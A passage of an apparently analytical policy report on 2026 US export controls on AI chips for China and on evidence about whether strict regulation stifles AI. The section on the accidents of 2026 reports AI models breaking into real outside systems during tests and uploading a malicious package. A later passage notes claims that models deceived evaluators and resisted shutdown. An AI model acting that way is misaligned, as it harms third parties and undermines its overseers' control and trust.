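A Chinese company could also rent better chips than it could buy. Since January, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips like the Nvidia H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify for this review, but a data center in Singapore could rent them to a Chinese customer.

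Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reported early in the year that the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole. BIS released its own rule on 16 November (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026), apparently before the bill became law. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had sold remote access to Chinese companies.

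### Who needs a license

The main control applies worldwide. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly likely, so sellers cannot avoid the license requirement by not asking. The rule also applies if the data center supplies companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, or foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies, including Chinese ones.

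If a data center takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator must apply for a license. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening to block their future chip supplies, which is easier to justify legally than punishing them for a service it used to allow. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

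A separate control covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips going there now need a license even if no Chinese company is involved. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The first four countries belong to APEC, and the license requirement took effect on the same day that Trump promised their representatives he would not let anyone stifle AI.

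BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls on the whole country.

### What the threshold allows

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many data centers still use, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them:

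12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760

The number is only about 330 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The control applies to data center chips above a certain performance level and to servers that contain them, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster adds that a foreign server maker cannot avoid the control by building a few American chips into a mostly foreign machine, as it sometimes can under other export rules.

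BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. An operator can use this exemption only for chips that do nothing else. These imaginary cases show how the rule would work:

| Case | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A data center in Japan gets 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The data center gets 500 H100s for the developer, its only Chinese customer | No |
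| A Chinese online store rents 2,000 H100s there, only to recommend products | No, subject to reporting |
| A Malaysian company buys 500 H100s to serve Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company sends 500 H100s to its own data center in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, subject to reporting |

A developer could not train one of the largest models on what remains. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

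Smaller models can be trained with fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, one of the best open models of 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same training would take about five months on 760 such chips. Developers have since found ways to get more from the same computing power, so the threshold will probably allow better models each year unless BIS lowers it.

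A company could not easily get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centers. BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, and chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. But the company could spread smaller experiments across unconnected sites, or use those sites to answer customers' questions with a model it had already trained.

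The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from certain countries to have advanced chips manufactured elsewhere. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of Biden's presidency that the Commerce Department had already abandoned in May 2025. The new controls cover fewer countries, so Trump can fairly say that he has replaced Biden's system with a narrower one.

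### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Reuters attributes this forecast to unnamed people familiar with the matter. They may well know Moonshot's plans, but a company's forecast of its own troubles is hard to check, and Moonshot might exaggerate them to win a license or to get more chips from the Chinese government. Moonshot also may not lose all access, because BIS reviews applications case by case and does not restrict smaller amounts of computing power.

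Even if the forecast is right, Moonshot's progress would not necessarily halve. A company that releases a model once a year can put a year's improvements into it. Its customers would wait longer for the improvements, though, and some might switch to an American model.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another. The source expected the new rule to delay GLM-5.5 further, perhaps into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

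The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also blames both the rule and the clampdown on distillation. Their effects will be hard to separate, and "dire" may be premature. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, better methods can make up for some of the missing chips.

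The rule may already be affecting data centers. The Business Times reported that operators in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but it could have other causes.

### China's response

China objected before Trump arrived. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

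No public account of the Shenzhen meeting seems to mention Trump and Xi discussing chips. Xi may have been alluding to the rule when he asked at the plenary for a "nondiscriminatory environment". They could also have discussed the rule privately, since it gives them something to bargain over. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and can change the rule afterwards.

### The defense bill

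Congress may leave Trump with less to offer China in negotiations. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one would bar American companies from selling Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least 18 months. The plan needed no further approval from individual lawmakers, but neither chamber had yet passed the final bill.

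Unlike the November rule, this ban would be a statute, so Trump could not relax it in a deal with Xi unless the bill allowed him to. That may be much of its appeal. In September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Trump could veto the defense bill, but Congress overrode him when he vetoed one in 2020.

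Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the main chip bill, now calls it "SI Overwatch". He said that over 60% of Americans oppose sending China the best chips. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that in the survey he cited, only 57% favored strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips, while 64% thought chip policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

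### Whether this is AI regulation

The administration treats the rule as national security policy. BIS (2026) said it was committed to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from those who would misuse it. The rule lists dangers including cyberattacks, disinformation and better weapons of mass destruction. Advanced AI could plausibly help with all of them, and governments have long restricted exports for such reasons.

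A rule can protect national security and still regulate AI. The BIS rule restricts who may train large models on American chips, but exempts the same chips when they are used only to recommend products. BIS writes that the rule will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on those chips, which is very close to stifling Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That lead may help national security, but it also helps American companies make money.

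Critics can also object that the United States is controlling AI beyond its borders. A Malaysian data center serving a Chinese customer now needs permission from Washington, although neither company is American. Vance made a similar complaint in Paris about European rules for American companies. The administration's best answer is that American companies designed the chips and the United States may set conditions on their sale.

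The chip rule is consistent with Trump's speech if he was rejecting "globalist" regulation, because one national government wrote it to protect that nation's interests, but not if he was rejecting "robust" regulation. Unlike most of the AI rules he attacks, it has no safety requirements. American developers can rent as many chips as they like, while Chinese developers need a license, regardless of how careful they are.

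### Chips and trust

The rule complicates the safety talks because some of the same people are responsible for both. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also been the main American spokesman on AI talks with China. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether he wants to make their AI safer or only to slow its development, though he may want both.

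If a Chinese model escaped from a test, Beijing might hesitate to report it through the planned incident channel, because Washington could cite the warning as a reason to restrict more chips. American officials had already used export controls against Anthropic in June.

Chip limits could also make a future agreement harder to check. When a Chinese company trains its models in Malaysia, someone outside China knows roughly how much computing power it uses and can switch the machines off. If the limits lead the company to move the work to a data center in China with Chinese chips, foreigners will know less. Licensing partly offsets this, because applicants will have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers, and BIS could in principle make safety testing a condition of approval.

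Supporters can argue that the limits make caution easier, because an American company with a longer lead can spend another month testing a model without falling behind a Chinese rival. The extra time would reduce the risk only if the company spent it on testing, and competition from other American companies would still give it a reason to hurry.

In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Its reaction to the chip rule was milder. Xi went ahead with the meeting in Shenzhen and, on the day the rule took effect, asked Trump to cooperate on AI safety.

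## Whether strict regulation stifles AI

Economists have found that regulation can reduce innovation, but their best evidence comes from French employment law and European privacy law, not from AI. The few companies that build frontier models spend very little on paperwork and lose more from delays. The case for strict rules is also incomplete, because the rules now in force would probably not have prevented this year's worst accidents and attacks.

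### How rules can slow AI or help it

Compliance takes money, and employees who write reports for a regulator have less time to improve the product. Delay can be worse, since a model held for two months awaiting approval earns nothing in that time and may be out of date when it is released. Even before regulators enforce a rule, a company may drop a product because it cannot tell whether the rule covers it. Companies can also take their products elsewhere. In 2024 Apple and Meta both held back AI products in the EU and blamed European regulation, though their main complaints were not about the AI Act.

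Rules can also help an industry. People board planes partly because they assume somebody has inspected the aircraft. A hospital may refuse to buy diagnostic software until it knows who pays when the software is wrong, and a liability law can settle that. Preventing accidents also matters commercially. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American utilities canceled dozens of planned reactors, although rising costs were already hurting the industry.

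*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends the EU's AI Act, arguing that it reduces uncertainty. The Act lets a developer test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The developer faces no fines under the Act during the test if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. This is a sensible idea, but the paper describes how the testing program should work and does not measure its results.

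The effect of a rule also depends on how strict it is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which one company provides an AI model and other firms build products on it. Without regulation, the products reach a safety level *k*ₘ. If the provider invests *n* in safety, its work contributes *n*^ρ to each product, where ρ sets how much of the effort carries over. Each firm then adds only what is missing:

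*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Suppose *k*ₘ is 10 and ρ is ½. A provider that invests 36 contributes 6, and each firm adds 4. If a regulator makes the provider invest 64, it contributes 8 and each firm cuts its contribution to 2, so the products are as safe as before. The rule makes them safer only if it requires the provider to invest more than 100, and an overly strict rule might drive the provider out of the market.

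Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI companies, so the model cannot show which laws are too strict. But it suggests that a mild law can fail to improve safety even if it doesn't stifle anyone.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best study of how regulation in general affects innovation is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023). It covers France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with its staff. A firm with 49 employees therefore has less reason to invent, because a useful invention may make it grow past the threshold and take on these duties.

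Aghion and colleagues used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation mainly by patents, according to ITIF (2021), an American think tank. They found that the share of innovating firms dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below that size also responded much less than others when demand for their products rose. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

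Firms near the threshold gave up only incremental innovation. When they did innovate, they tended to attempt something more radical.

This careful study supports Trump's claim that regulation can hold back innovation, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier AI. OpenAI is so far above any threshold for small companies that it has no reason to stay under one. The closest parallel is California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, since a developer planning a run slightly above it might stop short. The French result also doesn't show that safety rules would spare radical advances in AI, because a rule on dangerous models might restrict what a firm may invent, which employment law does not.

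### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI because it regulates data and software. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that launches of new apps fell by half. In their model of the market, app use and the benefit to consumers both fell by about a third in the long run.

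Those are very large effects, and the study may overstate them. The University of Oxford (2022) published a response pointing out that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the law. Without one, it is hard to separate the law's effects from those of other changes around 2018, such as Google tightening its own requirements for apps.

The law also had benefits that a count of apps does not capture. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary from the American economics research organization that circulated the study, says that European apps became less intrusive. Someone who values privacy might accept fewer apps in exchange.

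Investment followed a similar pattern. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' monthly deals with American start-ups rose from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect, while their deals with EU start-ups fell from around 80 to 50. The American start-ups serve as a rough comparison group, so this evidence is stronger than a before-and-after count. But European investors also made fewer deals with American start-ups. The law may have left them with less money to invest, or European venture capital may have had problems unrelated to the law.

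GDPR probably reduced the number of small software companies in Europe. A frontier developer also trains on personal data and must comply with the same law, but it can afford to. Many of the apps that disappeared came from individuals or tiny firms, so their experience is weak evidence of how a safety test would affect Google.

### The AI Act and state laws

Few studies have examined AI laws themselves. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, found that when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, shares of companies that combined a strong presence in the EU with fast AI hiring gained more than others. Investors apparently thought that experience with European regulators would be an advantage.

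The finding fits the complaint that regulation protects established companies from newcomers, but not the idea that investors saw the law as a disaster for AI companies in Europe. Because the study compares companies with one another, it cannot show whether the Act helped or harmed AI as a whole. The 2021 proposal also hardly covered general-purpose models.

Critics of European regulation can point to investment totals. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI companies worldwide in 2025, and the whole EU received barely as much as Britain, according to *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026). Britain has no general AI law, but it kept most of GDPR after leaving the EU, so privacy law cannot explain the difference. Britain has also long had more venture capital than its neighbors.

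American state laws are too new for good studies. Eleven months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, which suggests that the law has not burdened them very much.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consulting firms. Under the Act, a company that sells high-risk AI, such as hiring software, needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for testing, keeping records and correcting faults. The study estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year.

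At the top of that range, the first year costs €401,400. The comparison below uses an imaginary start-up and an imaginary leading laboratory.

| | Start-up | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €40 billion |
| First-year cost | €401,400 | €401,400 |
| Share of revenue | 20% | 0.001% |

The start-up could hardly survive many rules like this one. The figure is close to a worst case because, as CEPS pointed out, many companies already have such a system and most AI products are not high-risk. Still, the burden on a small company could be heavy.

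A frontier laboratory has different duties under the Act, and they probably cost more. Even if they cost a hundred times as much, about €40 million, they would take only 0.1% of its revenue. Delay would be more expensive. If a new model would raise the laboratory's revenue by 10%, holding it back for 30 days would cost:

€40 billion × 0.10 × 30/365 ≈ €330 million

That is eight times the assumed cost of compliance, though still under 1% of revenue. The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and do not return. A government that wants to avoid stifling AI should therefore exempt small companies from paperwork and set firm deadlines for its own reviews of large ones. SB 53 already exempts small companies, but the Trump administration set no firm deadline for its review when it held back GPT-5.6.

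### Losing to China

Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make America lose its lead over China, as Swartz (2026) noted in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. For that to happen, rules would have to delay American companies by more than their lead while Chinese companies kept advancing.

China's best models seem to be some months behind America's, and the gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The new American chip rule makes it harder for Chinese companies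 to make up the shortfall by renting computing power.

More than a third of Americans, however, think China leads the world in AI, according to a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026).

The lead is not safe, however. Epoch compared two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese researchers can also invent better algorithms, which Anthropic's Kaplan says have driven most recent progress.

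How much a rule reduces the American lead in AI depends on whether it delays each model by a fixed time or slows research. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If every new American model has to wait one month for a government test, and the laboratories keep working on the next model meanwhile, the lead falls to five months and stays there. If a rule instead makes American research 10% slower, the lead shrinks by about 1.2 months every year and is gone in five years. An indefinite pause would end the lead in six months.

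So the argument about China is strong against a long pause that only America observes, but weak against a short test before release. For a sense of scale, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A rule that bound every American company would have a larger effect, because one company's delay does little when its rivals continue.

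China's record also counts against the idea that regulation determines which country leads in AI. The Chinese government has tested chatbots before release since 2023. The country's developers have nonetheless stayed fairly close to their American rivals with much less computing power, though they might have done better without the rules.

### The accidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted evidence that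 the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta also confirmed a break-in during one of its tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered companies' systems.

Existing rules would probably not have prevented these break-ins. Under SB 53, no official checks how a company has set up its test network. The EU's duty to report serious incidents might have brought the break-ins to light sooner. Trump's June order covers models before their release and relies on hacking tests much like the ones that went wrong. A law that required more of these tests without saying how to contain them could cause more accidents.

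A narrower rule might have worked. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to meet containment standards before they begin. A similar rule for AI could require someone outside the team to confirm that a test network is cut off from the internet. That would cost little and hardly slow research. The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the bills now before Congress, because it includes resident evaluators and liability for developers. An evaluator could miss a wrong setting as easily as an engineer, but liability would give companies a stronger reason to check.

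### The autumn cyberattacks

People are also deliberately using AI agents to attack others. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that many of these breaches probably involved AI.

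Regulation would have a harder time preventing these attacks. The British agency found that the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. American rules on new frontier models would not apply to the open models already in circulation, many of which are Chinese. Requiring companies to verify customers' identities might reduce the reselling, but everyone else would lose some privacy.

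The agency also said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Laws requiring companies to install updates and protect passwords would probably have done more good this autumn than any of the frontier AI bills. This could change if attackers get models that find previously unknown flaws, the danger that prompted the June order.

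### What Americans want

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Some 68% chose too little and 8% too much (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) found that 76% of 2,980 people surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little. The share was 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% favored more regulation and 12% less.

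Respondents can say they want more regulation without considering its drawbacks, so questions that mention a possible drawback are more useful. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a 2025 Gallup survey both mentioned slower development. A Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* contrasted public protection with innovation. Change Research, Swartz's polling company, asked about losing the lead to China, and Politico asked about falling behind, as Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

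| Source | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
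| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Politico poll, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | Split |

Support seems to weaken when a question presents falling behind as a consequence of safety. The wording matters a lot, because "careful" sounds more attractive than "fall behind". When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara, 2025).

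The public also gives competing with China lower priority than Trump does. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

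Trump's position in Shenzhen has more support if he meant only international rules. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49%, including six in ten Republicans, wanted it to act independently. His campaign against state laws is much less popular. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, though the institute favors regulation and may have worded its questions to encourage that result.

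These polls show that many voters would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety, so proving that rules slow AI would not be enough to win the argument against strict regulation. The polls can't show whether regulation stifles AI, because most respondents have never read an AI bill and a majority can be wrong about economics.

### Companies, investors and safety groups

The companies disagree with one another. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that AI executives agreed at a White House lunch on 29 September to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Amodei has gone further than most. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

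A company can want regulation for selfish reasons, and many people suspect this of the AI industry. In a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said industry-drafted rules are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

Some of the largest investors oppose strict rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favor light regulation. The firm argues that start-ups cannot afford the compliance costs that large companies can, and that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it. The compliance example supports the first argument, but the second is less convincing for accidents inside a laboratory, where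 there is no criminal user to punish.

Safety groups generally want binding standards for the most advanced models. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarizes their argument that models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures manageable today would be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure. Others want to stop development altogether. On 12 November, a week before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).
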